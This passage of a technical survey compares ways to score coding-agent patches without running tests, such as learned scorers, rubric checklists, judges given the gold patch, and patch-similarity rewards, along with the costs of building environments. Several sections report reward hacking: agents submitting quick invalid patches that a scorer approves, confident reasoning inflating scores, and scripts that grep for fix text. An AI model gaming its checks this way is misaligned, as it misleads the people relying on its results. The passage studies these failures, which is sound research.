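Removing the record lowered performance by 5.2 points, even though whether a bug is fixed depends only on the patch. Jain and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. They also examined which passages received the most weight in the scorer's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, when it approved a wrong SymPy patch. In the top two passages, the agent said that its fix worked. An agent that confidently describes a wrong patch could therefore get a high score.

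In the table, removing the stated reasoning lowered the score by just 1.4 points, which suggests that it is only part of the explanation. Most of the record's value seems to lie in the commands the agent ran and their output. A script that reproduced the bug before the edit and ran cleanly afterwards is good evidence for the patch. But that evidence comes from running code, so a scorer that relies on it may do worse with agents that cannot run the project.

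The combined method first discards all but the scorer's highest-ranked patches. It then drops any that pass fewer existing tests than the best of them, and ranks the rest by

- combined score = number of generated tests passed + learned score

The learned score is between 0 and 1, so a patch that passes one more test always ranks higher, and the score only breaks ties. The initial cut probably limits the damage from toxic tests, because a wrong patch needs a high learned score before such a test can help it. Without this cut, the result falls from 51.0% to 49.8%.

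Over half of the improvement came from the projects' existing tests. Adding only these to the scorer raised the resolve rate from about 43% to 47.4%, and the generated tests added the remaining 3.6 points.

### A checklist written from the repository

Raghavendra and colleagues hid the coding agent's record from their judge so that persuasive reasoning could not affect the score. In their method, Agentic Rubrics, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue. The items cover which code should change, what the issue asks for, how the program should behave when it runs, and whether the patch avoids shortcuts such as weakening a test. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a candidate patch and marks each item met or not met.

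- score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

A checklist for `last_n` might require an empty list for n = 0 (weight 3), the whole list when n exceeds its length (weight 3), and no changes outside the function (weight 1). Patch A would score 1, while Patches B and C would each score 4/7, or 0.57. Even with the checklist, GPT-5 could score Patch C incorrectly if it missed that the patch's starting point can become negative.

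The team compared several ways of choosing among 16 patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified, using patches from two open models:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Highest average similarity to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
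| GPT-5 judging each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist beat the direct judgement by about four points with both models. Reading the repository accounts for some of this advantage. When Claude wrote the checklist from the issue alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. The method also needs a strong model to write the checklist. With checklists written by Qwen3-32B, the resolve rate for the Qwen3-Coder patches was about 43%, not far above random choice.

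Raghavendra and colleagues measure how well the scores match test results using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The checklist reached 0.886. Some of that figure may come from differences between issues, since patches for easy issues are more likely to pass, and recognising an easy issue does not help to choose among its patches.

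When a patch passes the tests but gets a low checklist score, either the tests or the checklist may be flawed. In one Matplotlib issue, code crashed when it received no renderer, the object that draws a figure. A candidate patch avoided the crash by returning a bounding box of size zero. It passed every hidden test but got a low checklist score.

Across 100 issues, the team had GPT-5 classify the failed checklist items for patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the items as useful, mostly because they identified a missed root cause or an unhandled case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the issue. These percentages are only a rough guide, because GPT-5 had also done the grading and no person checked its classifications. The developers' own patches averaged 0.82 on Claude's checklists, which also suggests that some items require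 more than a correct fix.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the checklist only for choosing patches. They warn that an agent trained on its scores might learn to satisfy the items without fixing the bug.

### Judging patches against each other

A reviewer who sees several fixes for the same bug can notice that one handles a case the others miss. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a scorer called R4P, described in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*. It reads the issue and four candidate patches, writes out its reasoning, and lists the patches it judges correct. It is given no tests, gold patch, agent records or repository files.

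R4P's training labels still came from tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote six patches for each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 issues, and the team ran the tests on all 14,628 patches. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the share of correct verdicts in each group of patches as the reward. Random guessing earns full reward half the time on a single patch but only one time in 16 on a group of four, so a high reward on a group is better evidence of sound reasoning. Training on single patches was unstable and produced little improvement.

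The test set contained 1,340 patches from four agents, about half of them correct. The original model's accuracy was 55.9% when it judged patches one at a time and 61.9% when it judged them in groups. Training raised the group accuracy to 72.2%. GPT-5 reached 76.2% in the same group format with no special training, so R4P's main advantage is that it comes close to GPT-5's accuracy with a much smaller model.

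R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different, but was lower in between. It also tended to be lower for patches that changed few lines, which is a serious limitation because many real fixes are short and R4P cannot look up the surrounding code.

One of R4P's errors involved Django middleware, optional components that process web requests. Django converted a request handler to suit each component and kept the converted version even if the component then disabled itself. Two correct patches stored the converted handler separately until the component had loaded. Two wrong patches loaded the component before converting the handler, so the component received the wrong kind of handler. R4P accepted both correct patches and one of the wrong ones, because its reasoning reversed the order of these steps. It made the same mistake on the other wrong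 patch but rejected it for an unrelated reason, which still counted as a correct answer.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a scorer as inaccurate as R4P could train an agent. They built Mini-SE, an agent based on Qwen3-32B that can search and edit code but not run it, and trained it with R4P's verdicts as the only reward. Mini-SE resolved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 10 percentage points more than before training, and 32.8% when R4P chose among 16 patches. Its test results improved along with its reward, so there was no sign that it was learning to exploit R4P's mistakes.

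The gain shows that an agent can learn from imperfect verdicts. But Xu and colleagues report no matching run of Mini-SE with test results as the reward, so the experiment does not show how much the imperfections limited the gain. R4P also stayed fixed while the agent changed, and they expect that its verdicts could become less reliable in longer training.

### Predicting the test report

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict test results. Their system, SWE-World, lets agents train without an installed copy of each project. Its scorer reads the issue, the agent's patch, the gold patch, the test code and a short analysis of the bug by another model. It then outputs its reasoning, a report on which tests would pass, and a final score of 1 or 0.

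The training data were 21,000 real test reports, split evenly between successes and failures. The team gave another model each true result and had it generate reasoning that could have led to that result. They then removed examples whose reasoning gave away the answer.

The 32-billion-parameter scorer agreed with real test runs on 75.4% of patches, and the 72-billion-parameter version agreed on 77.0%. GLM-4.7, a general model with no special training for the task, reached 76.8%. Both trained scorers had a precision of 78%, so 22% of the patches they approved failed the real tests.

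The written reasoning was essential. In an experiment with 4,000 training examples, a scorer that gave only the report and verdict was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for one that reasoned first. When Sun and colleagues used a scorer without reasoning as a training reward, the agent's rollouts became much shorter after about 20 steps because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the scorer approved.

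With the reasoning included, the scorer raised the resolve rate of SWE-World's own agent from 55.0% for a single attempt to 68.2% by choosing among eight. The scorer from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% on the same patches, but the comparison is unfair because SWE-World's scorer was given the gold patch and the hidden tests. For the same reason, the 68.2% does not show what the agent could achieve on a new issue.

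A second SWE-World model predicts the output of commands while the agent works, and it also reads the gold patch. When an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 received these predictions instead of real output, its resolve rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2%. The agent never sees the gold patch, but the predicted output could contain hints about the fix.

### How much the judge can see

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave a judge model the gold patch and the test code, as in SWE-World, and also let it explore the repository. They had it judge 200 patches from an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and checked its verdicts against real test runs.

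| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| difflib similarity to the gold patch, best threshold | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, single answer from the issue and patches | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exploring the repository | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exploring with a structured template | 93% |

The 73% for difflib is inflated because Ugare and Chandra chose the threshold using the same 200 patches they used to score it. Access to the repository made almost no difference until they added the template, which requires the judge to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before concluding.

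A Django bug with two-digit years shows how the template helps. One patch called `format()` on the year, and a judge without the template assumed that this was Python's built-in function. With the template, the judge searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format()`, which expects a date, so the call would raise an error. The remaining mistakes came from incomplete tracing, guesses about outside libraries whose code was unavailable, and real differences that the judge dismissed as unimportant.

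Since this judge is given the tests, its accuracy measures how well it predicts whether a patch will pass them. If a test wrongly requires a particular function name, the judge can use that requirement to predict that a correct patch will fail. That prediction counts as accurate even though it reproduces the test's false reject.

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the judge read the gold patch but not the tests. Their model writes two to four questions about the fix, such as where it should take effect and what else it could break. Copies of the model search the repository for answers, and the model then scores the patch. On rollouts from SWE-bench Verified, it had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 without special training, 0.64 for the R2E-Gym scorer and 0.61 for the SWE-Gym scorer.

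Most of Dockerless's lead over the older scorers must come from sources other than exploration, such as the gold patch and the model's training, because it still reached 0.78 with no questions. In one case, though, Dockerless avoided an error that both text similarity and an older scorer made. A correct Matplotlib patch put a condition inside an existing line, whereas the developers had introduced a new variable. The patch scored 0.47 on text similarity and 0.04 with the scorer from DeepSWE, another open coding agent. Dockerless gave it 0.996 after confirming that the fix covered both axes of the plot.

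| Scorer | Reads besides the issue and patch | Agreement with tests | Can judge a new issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Agent's record | 72% accuracy | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Three other patches | 72% accuracy | Yes |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Checklist based on the repository | 0.89 AUC | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gold patch, repository | 0.81 AUC | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Gold patch, test code | 77% accuracy | No |
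| Ugare and Chandra | Gold patch, test code, repository | 93% accuracy | No |

These figures come from different sets of patches, so small differences between them mean little. They also depend on the underlying model. Ugare and Chandra's judge and SWE-World's scorer both read the gold patch and the tests, but Ugare and Chandra's judge ran on a much stronger model and used the template.

The scorers that need a gold patch are useful mainly for training on old issues whose projects no longer install. For a new issue, a developer would have to use one of the first three, all of which make more mistakes than a good set of tests.

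Results on old benchmarks may also overstate how well a judge handles new issues, because a model that remembers the gold patch from its training data can compare a candidate with that patch even when researchers withhold it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) reduces this risk by asking a judge to predict test results for 113 tasks written in 2026 and marked for exclusion from training data. The median solution is 844 lines long, so the judge must also follow far more code than in a typical SWE-bench patch.

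## What each signal costs to produce

To test patches, a laboratory pays once to build and store an environment, then pays for every rollout to start a container and run the tests. Execution-free signals avoid most of the one-off costs, but they are not always cheaper overall because they have running costs of their own, such as the computing time a large model needs to read the agent's whole record. Some also need test results for training.

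### Building the environments

The most expensive step is getting an old version of a project to run again. *daVinci-Env* reports that its collection, OpenSWE, cost $891,000 to build, or $19.66 for each of its 45,320 environments. The work took 64 machines about two weeks. The team started with about 572,000 pull requests, of which about 8% became working environments.

Many of those environments were of little use for training because their issues were too easy or impossible. To find the useful ones, the team had the model GLM-4.7 attempt each issue four times and kept successful rollouts only from issues it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, for a total of $163 per environment kept.

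*Change2Task* (2026) reports much lower prices. Its 900 tasks cost $1,917 with a separate environment for each, and $1,710, or $1.90 per task, when tasks from the same project shared an installation. Sharing cut the cost of computing from $1,080 to $450 and of storage from $270 to $78, but raised the cost of automation and models from $567 to $1,183. The tenfold difference from OpenSWE shows that environments have no standard price. The price depends on the projects, the model and the number of failed attempts.

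Automated builds still fail often. *EnvAgent* (2026), published in November, describes a team of agents that built 43.5 of 54 repositories on average, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. A failed attempt can also take a long time. The *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) benchmark allows 30 minutes to build an environment and 45 minutes to run its tests, and repeats the tests three times to catch flaky ones.

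Training a smaller model to build the environments can lower the cost. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, trained at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. On 320 pull requests, it built 78.4% of the environments and Claude Opus 4.5 built 77.8%, so the gain was in speed and cost rather than accuracy. The model succeeded on 85% of Python projects but only 58% of those in C and C++. At OpenSWE's price per environment, the 807,693 environments that Chen and colleagues eventually built would have cost about $16 million.

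Some builders also wrote test scripts that searched the source files for text from the gold patch instead of running the code. Such a script fails before the fix and passes after it, as a real test would, but it is a static metric and would reject a correct patch with different wording. Chen and colleagues had a model inspect every script and send back the ones that did this. Without that check, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate would have appeared to be 85%.

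### Storing and running the containers

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of the environment. SWE-Gym has one image for each of its 2,400 tasks, and these images take up 6 terabytes, or 2.5 gigabytes per task. SWE-smith, another training collection, inserts artificial bugs into the same version of a project, so many tasks can share an image, and the images for all 50,000 tasks take up 295 gigabytes.

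Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *SWE-MiniSandbox* and built a lighter alternative to containers. It gives each rollout a private directory that Linux isolates from the rest of the machine, and stores only the project and its Python packages, compressed. This reduced the storage for SWE-bench Verified from 605 to 89 gigabytes. The reported saving for SWE-smith is proportionally larger, from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes, but the team kept only the 20,000 or so tasks that worked with the default installation commands, so the two SWE-smith totals may not cover the same tasks.

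Yuan and colleagues also timed each stage of a rollout while training three small agents with reinforcement learning. They ran 128 rollouts at once and gave each agent at most five minutes. The averages for the three agents are:

| Stage of a rollout | Containers | Lighter sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 90 s | 24 s |
| The agent's work | 264 s | 248 s |
| Final tests | 16 s | 10 s |

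With containers, the final tests took about 4% of the total time, and preparing the environment took nearly six times as long as testing. When the number of containers on one training machine increased from 64 to 256, preparation time rose from 67 to 124 seconds, while test time stayed at 16 or 17 seconds.

With 256 rollouts on one machine, the lighter sandbox was slower than containers, taking 551 seconds per rollout against 431, though adding a second machine cut this to 259. It also isolates programs less strictly than containers do, so Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for untrusted code. It accepted 7 patches from one agent and 11 from another that the standard containers had rejected. These false accepts came from known gaps in the setup. For example, the team ignored failing tests for a few issues because it could not repair their environments.

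### How much data each signal can use

Patch similarity needs no execution environment, so it can draw on far more of GitHub's history. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) copied 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million merged pull requests, of which about 11 million remained after filtering out automated updates, empty changes and other noise. Two months later, R2E-Gym had 8,135 executable tasks, so similarity had about 1,350 times as much raw material. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still put earlier execution-based training at around 10,000 issues and gave this as the reason for choosing a reward that runs no code.

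Executable collections have since grown quickly. The sizes of SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE in the table come from a comparison in *daVinci-Env*.

| Collection | Tasks | Needs a working environment |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL (February 2025) | about 11 million | No |
| R2E-Gym (April 2025) | 8,135 | Yes |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,700 | Yes |
| OpenSWE (March 2026) | 45,320 | Yes |
| Scale-SWE (2026) | 100,000, of which 20,200 are public | Yes |
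| SWE-Universe (February 2026) | 807,693 | Yes |

SWE-Universe covers 52,960 repositories in many programming languages and appears to be the largest executable collection. *SWE-MILE* (September 2026) still uses it as the example of building environments at the million scale. Its size reduces the gap with SWE-RL from about 1,350-fold to 14-fold. Not every developer has that much data. *GLM-5* (2026) reports building just over 10,000 environments from real issues for one leading open model.

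Even the 14-fold gap overstates the advantage of similarity. Chen and colleagues cut 33.3 million pull requests to about a million by removing very large changes and those without tests, and by giving priority to those with a linked issue. They then built environments for about three-quarters of the remainder, so most of the losses came before anyone tried to install a project. Many of the 11 million pull requests in SWE-RL would also be unsuitable for training on issues, and Wei and colleagues used only a subset in which a linked issue described a bug.

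They also needed far fewer than 11 million. Their training run had 1,600 steps with 32 issues each, so it used at most 51,200 different issues. SWE-Universe has almost 16 times as many. The supply of executable tasks no longer limits a run of this size, although their quality may. Chen and colleagues found vague descriptions and tests that did not match the issue, and their model for detecting such faults agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

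### Hidden costs of execution-free signals

Preparing data for a similarity reward can require a large model. When Wei and colleagues showed their model only the files the developers had changed, it learned to edit every file it saw. They then had a 70-billion-parameter model list other relevant files for each pull request, so that the training examples included files that needed no changes. The reward also needs a gold patch, the developers' own fix, so it works only on issues that have already been resolved.

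Comparing the meaning of two patches costs more than comparing their text. For the Nemotron-Cascade reward, Wang and colleagues asked a 72-billion-parameter model whether the agent's patch and the gold patch were similar in meaning, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Each training step had 128 issues with 16 rollouts each, so it could require up to 2,048 calls to the large model. (Exact copies of the gold patch, unchanged code and patches that could not be parsed got fixed scores.)

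A learned scorer that reads the agent's whole record needs a longer prompt. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, counted the tokens for eight rollouts on each SWE-bench Verified issue:

| Agent's model | Eight rollouts | Scoring them with SWE-RM | Added by scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25.19 million tokens | 0.48 million | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.11 million tokens | 0.16 million | 3.1% |

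This is 60,000 tokens per rollout for the first model and 20,000 for the second. Scoring, like the final tests in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, is a small addition to the agent's own work, so replacing the tests with a scorer saves little if the agent still completes every rollout.

Larger savings are possible because a scorer, unlike tests, doesn't need a finished patch. Yao and colleagues trained an agent on rollouts that stopped after 40 steps, with a model scoring the progress so far. Up to the same point in training, this took 52.7% fewer tokens than completing the rollouts and testing the patches. But GPT-5.6 Sol had written the scoring criteria from earlier rollouts that already had test results, and the 52.7% figure does not account for that preparation.

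SWE-World removes containers from the agent's training. The agent searches and edits real files, which needs no installation, and only the commands that run project code go to a model that predicts their output. SWE-World could therefore collect 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any of them. The predictions were good enough for teaching by imitation. An agent trained on 5,700 rollouts with predicted output resolved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 5,700 rollouts from real containers resolved 51.4%.

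SWE-World replaces installation work and CPU time with GPU time, which makes most sense for projects that nobody can get to run. During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues had to run two 32-billion-parameter models, one to predict command output and one to score the final patch, each with a 128,000-token context window. Training the first model also required 26,000 command outputs from real containers, in addition to the test reports used to train the scorer. Having the first model reason before each prediction raised the agent's resolve rate by only 0.8 points, so they left this out to save time.

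### A budget for one training run

A run the size of SWE-RL's shows how these costs compare. It has 51,200 issues with 16 rollouts each, or 819,200 patches to score. The budget below uses these assumptions:

- Every issue is different and needs a new environment at OpenSWE's price of $19.66.
- An image takes 1.2 gigabytes, the average for SWE-bench Verified.
- A container needs 90 seconds to start and 16 seconds to run the tests.
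- Computing costs $0.33 an hour and storage about $0.05 per gigabyte, as in *Change2Task*.
- A similarity call takes a hundredth of a second.
- Comparing two patches with a large model takes 4,000 tokens, and scoring a full rollout takes 60,000. Both cost $0.30 per million tokens.

The time for a similarity call, the length of the comparison prompt and the token price are rough guesses. The other figures come from the measurements above.

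| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build the environments | 51,200 environments | $1,007,000 |
| Store them | 61 terabytes | $3,000 |
| Start the containers | 20,500 hours | $6,800 |
| Run the tests | 3,600 hours | $1,200 |
| Or: compute patch similarity | 2.3 hours | under $1 |
| Or: compare patches with a large model | 3.3 billion tokens | $1,000 |
| Or: score full rollouts with a learned scorer | 49 billion tokens | $14,700 |

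Similarity saves either $1,200 or about $1 million, depending on how the agent works. SWE-RL's model receives the relevant files in its prompt and writes a patch without running anything. Scoring its patches by similarity avoids all of the first four items, which testing would require.

An agent that runs code as it works needs the environments and containers whichever signal is used to score the result. At 264 seconds per rollout, the agent's work would take another 60,000 container-hours, or $20,000. The final tests would add $1,200 to a total cost of more than a million dollars. A learned scorer would cost 12 times as much as the tests it replaced.

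Building also costs less if a laboratory can reuse environments. At *Change2Task*'s price of $1.90 each, building would cost $97,000. The 45,320 OpenSWE environments are public and would supply most of what this run needs, leaving mainly the costs of storing and running them.

Slow tests can still add cost and delay. If each test run took five minutes instead of 16 seconds, testing would cost $22,800. The GPUs that train the model might also have to wait for the results. Even if all 512 test runs in a step ran at once, a five-minute wait at each of 1,600 steps would add up to 133 hours, compared with 7 hours for the 16-second tests. Running the tests in the background can avoid part of this delay. In Nemotron-Cascade's training on programming-contest problems, checking a batch of 1,024 answers took 1,172 seconds, and background checking reduced this to 416 seconds.

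## Patch similarity as a training reward

Patch similarity takes very little compute, but it ranks the three `last_n` patches in the wrong order. A model trained on it might learn to imitate developers' wording without fixing more bugs. Meta and NVIDIA have both trained models with it as a reward, and both models resolved more issues, though it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better fixes.

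### How SWE-RL works

Wei and colleagues at Meta published SWE-RL in February 2025. They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, and left every SWE-bench project out of the training data. Each of the 1,600 training steps has four parts:

1. Take 32 issues. For each one, write a prompt with the issue and the full text of the files that the developers changed, plus some related files that they didn't change.
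2. Have the model write 16 responses to each prompt. A response contains the model's reasoning and then its edits. Each edit names a file, copies the lines to find and gives the lines that should replace them.
3. Turn the edits into a patch and compute its reward.
4. Compute the advantages within each group of 16 and update the model once.

The reward has two cases:

- reward = −1 if the response has the wrong format
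- reward = difflib ratio between the model's patch and the gold patch otherwise

The ratio is never negative, so even a useless patch in the right format scores higher than a malformed response. Training uses GRPO, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from the original Llama.

The model practises only the repair itself, although it still has to find the faulty lines because the prompt contains whole files.

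### The 41.0% result

The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues describe as the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The reward used no tests, but this result relied on them heavily. For each issue, the scaffold, called Agentless Mini, had the model pick out suspicious files and write 500 patches. It then chose one patch as follows:

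1. Run the project's existing tests on every patch, and keep the patches that cause the fewest failures.
2. Have the model write tests that reproduce the bug, and run the best 30 on the remaining patches.
3. Group the patches that pass exactly the same new tests, and score each group.
4. Take the most common patch from the group with the highest score.

The group score is

- score = number of patches in the group × (number of new tests they pass)²

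Four patches that pass the same five tests score 100 and beat ten patches that pass the same three tests, which score 90. The model wrote 500 patches for each of 500 issues, or 250,000 in total. The resolve rate was 33.6% with 20 patches per issue and 40.0% with 160.

Wei and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that shows the effect of training more clearly. They gave each model the right files and did not use tests to choose a patch. Each model had one attempt per issue, except in the second row of the table.

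| Model | Responses in the right format | Issues resolved | Resolved, as a share of well-formatted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Original Llama, majority vote among 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| After supervised training | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Wei and colleagues trained the supervised model on the same pull requests. It learned to imitate reasoning and edits that the original Llama had written using the gold patch as a guide. The training mix also included general coding and conversation data.

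### How much of the gain is format

The original Llama failed on most issues because its edits were unusable. SWE-RL raised the resolve rate by 29.4 points, but it also raised the share of usable responses from about one in eight to nearly all. The last column of the table, the ratio of the two columns before it, shows no improvement over the original model.

That column is misleading in the other direction, though. The original Llama produced usable edits for only 61 issues, and those were probably easier than average, since a short edit is easier to format than a long one. If its 44% success rate held for all 500 issues, fixing the format alone would have brought it to about 42%, well above what the trained model achieved. So we can't tell from these figures exactly how much of the 29.4 points comes from formatting.

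The reward puts heavy weight on format early in training. Suppose two of the 16 responses to an issue are well formatted, with similarity scores of 0.5 and 0.9, and the other 14 each get −1. Those two get advantages of +2.27 and +2.98, and each malformed response gets −0.38. The model learns mainly to produce valid edits, and the large difference in similarity between the two patches matters much less.

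SWE-RL and the supervised model both produce usable edits about 96% of the time, so comparing them removes most of the format effect. SWE-RL leads by 5.2 points, or 26 issues. This is better evidence that SWE-RL improved the repairs, but it comes from one attempt per issue. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. The models also differ in more than the reward, since SWE-RL learned from its own attempts and the supervised model learned from written examples.

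Format also affects the gains that Wei and colleagues report outside software repair. On the MATH competition problems, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% under strict answer-format rules. When they also accepted another common answer format, the original Llama scored 70.9% and the trained model still scored 73.7%, so the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8. On predicting the output of short programs, the score rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but the supervised model reached 75.1%.

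### Exact match as the reward

Wei and colleagues also trained a version with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact copy of the gold patch and 0 for any other well-formatted patch. The average reward was still close to zero when training ended, because the model hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch exactly.

In GRPO, a group in which every usable patch scores 0 provides no signal about the quality of a repair. If each response had a 0.5% chance of an exact match, only about 8% of groups of 16 would contain at least one. The other groups could only train the model to avoid the −1 for bad format.

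The exact-match run therefore came close to rewarding format alone. It reached about the same format accuracy as the run with graded similarity but repaired fewer issues. Because the two runs differed only in the reward, this is the study's strongest evidence that the model learned something about repair from graded similarity.

A smaller experiment on a different task supports the same conclusion. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 pairs of old and new code to update code when a software library's functions change. They evaluated the model on a separate task, writing new programs with updated functions, by running tests on the programs. Before training, it passed 67.3% of these tasks on the first attempt.

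| Reward | Change in first-attempt pass rate |
|---|---|
| Format only | −2.3 points |
| Format and exact match | −1.2 |
| Format and edit similarity | +5.4 |
| Format and exact match, with a syntax check | +1.1 |
| Format and edit similarity, with a syntax check | +7.4 |

The model already followed the required format well before it was trained, so format can't explain the gain from the similarity reward. But this reward suits updating a function call better than fixing a bug. When a call is updated, the old code and a description of the change largely determine the new code, so correct answers vary less than correct bug fixes do.

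### What similarity teaches on `last_n`

Suppose Patches A, B and C are the three rollouts in a GRPO group, and each is scored by comparing its replacement line with the gold line. The table also shows what happens if a fourth response is malformed.

| Rollout | Behaviour | Reward | Advantage among the three patches | Advantage with a malformed fourth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | correct | 0.48 | −0.84 | +0.30 |
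| Patch B | bug remains | 0.99 | +1.41 | +0.98 |
| Patch C | fixes n = 0, breaks some larger n | 0.54 | −0.57 | +0.39 |
| Malformed | no usable patch | −1 | | −1.67 |

With only the three patches, the update makes the model more likely to write the patch that leaves the bug in place and less likely to write the correct one. Comparing whole diffs, as SWE-RL does, hardly changes this. The advantages become about −0.9 for A, +1.4 for B and −0.5 for C.

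Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward compares text rather than meaning, which may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different. They planned to let later versions of the model run code and interact with the repository.

Training can still help on average, partly because most groups contain responses worse than these. In the last column of the table, the malformed response lowers the average so much that even Patch A gets a positive advantage. A patch that edits the wrong function would have a similar but smaller effect. Weak models produce many such failures, and similarity is good at distinguishing them from reasonable attempts.

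Another reason is that some errors cancel out over many issues. Patch B scores well because the developers happened to write `>` where it has `>=`. On another issue `>=` may be correct, and the model will be rewarded for using it, so it doesn't develop a general preference for the wrong operator. Developers' patches do share some traits, such as editing the faulty code and leaving unrelated code alone, and the model is rewarded for these repeatedly.

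The resulting signal is weak, however. In the earlier example, correct patches average 0.80 and wrong ones 0.75. If half of the patches in a group are correct and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.15, the average advantage of a correct patch is 0.33 higher than that of a wrong one. With a perfect pass/fail reward, the difference would be 2. A similarity reward therefore needs many more rollouts to average out the noise, and more rollouts won't remove a bias that recurs across issues. If developers usually fix bugs with a short condition, for example, the model will keep losing reward for correct fixes that restructure the code.

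Similarity has one advantage over tests as a target, which is that a model can't reach the top score by exploiting a gap in the tests, because only the developers' own fix gets the full reward. The problem is with patches that score below 1, which include nearly everything the model writes.

### Asking a model to compare the patches

A judge that understands code could recognise that Patch A does the same thing as the gold patch. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this in Nemotron-Cascade, published in December 2025. The reward is the probability that the judge considers the two patches similar in meaning, with three exceptions:

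- 1 if the patch is identical to the gold patch
- 0 if it leaves the original code unchanged
- −1 if the program cannot parse it

The judge was Kimi-Dev-72B, an open model for software engineering. The reward therefore comes from a learned scorer that takes the gold patch as input, but it still measures similarity.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the judge was worth using by training a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward and again with textual similarity in place of the judge. They also tested a cutoff that changed every score below 0.5 to 0, reasoning that low similarity scores are mostly noise. They evaluated each model on SWE-bench Verified once with exactly the files that needed changes and once with the four files that a search step ranked highest. The percentages are averages of four attempts per issue.

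| Training reward | Resolved with the right files | Resolved with the top four files |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Textual similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Textual similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judged similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judged similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that judged similarity works better than textual similarity and that the cutoff helps only textual similarity, but the differences are very small. Without the cutoff, judged similarity scores 0.4 points higher with the right files, or two issues out of 500, and 1.1 points higher with the top four. The cutoff adds one issue to the textual result in the first column and two in the second.

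Most of these differences are smaller than the chance variation between attempts. Wang and colleagues also report how many issues each model solved at least once in four attempts. Based on those figures, the standard error of the difference between two averages in the table is roughly 0.9 points. Only the gains over the starting model in the last column, between 2.4 and 3.5 points, are clearly larger than that. Repeating the training could add further variation.

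In another experiment in the same study, Wang and colleagues kept the judged reward and varied the maximum length of the training prompts from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. The resolve rate with the right files ranged from 42.8% to 44.1%, a wider spread than the four rewards produced.

Prompt length may also explain why training helped more when the prompt contained the top four files than when it contained only the files to change. The starting model had learned only from the second kind of prompt. The new training added irrelevant files to some prompts, so the model could practise ignoring them. Any reward that penalizes edits in the wrong file could teach this, and both kinds of similarity penalize such edits.

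The cutoff can also make the model learn even more strongly to avoid a correct patch. On the single-line scores for `last_n`, it lowers Patch A's reward from 0.48 to 0 and its advantage from −0.84 to −1.26. Wang and colleagues also used textual similarity to choose training issues, dropping an issue as too easy if at least four of eight trial patches scored above 0.5. A simple bug with many possible fixes can look hard under that rule.

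The final stage of training used the judged reward with no cutoff and the full training procedure. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1% and the main 8-billion-parameter model from 31.6% to 37.2%. These gains are larger than those in the comparison of rewards, but this stage also used more rollouts per issue and, for the smaller model, lengthened the prompts in two steps. The highest published score, 53.8%, came from using existing and generated tests to choose among 32 patches from the larger model. SWE-RL's highest published score also relied on tests.

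### What later Nemotron models kept

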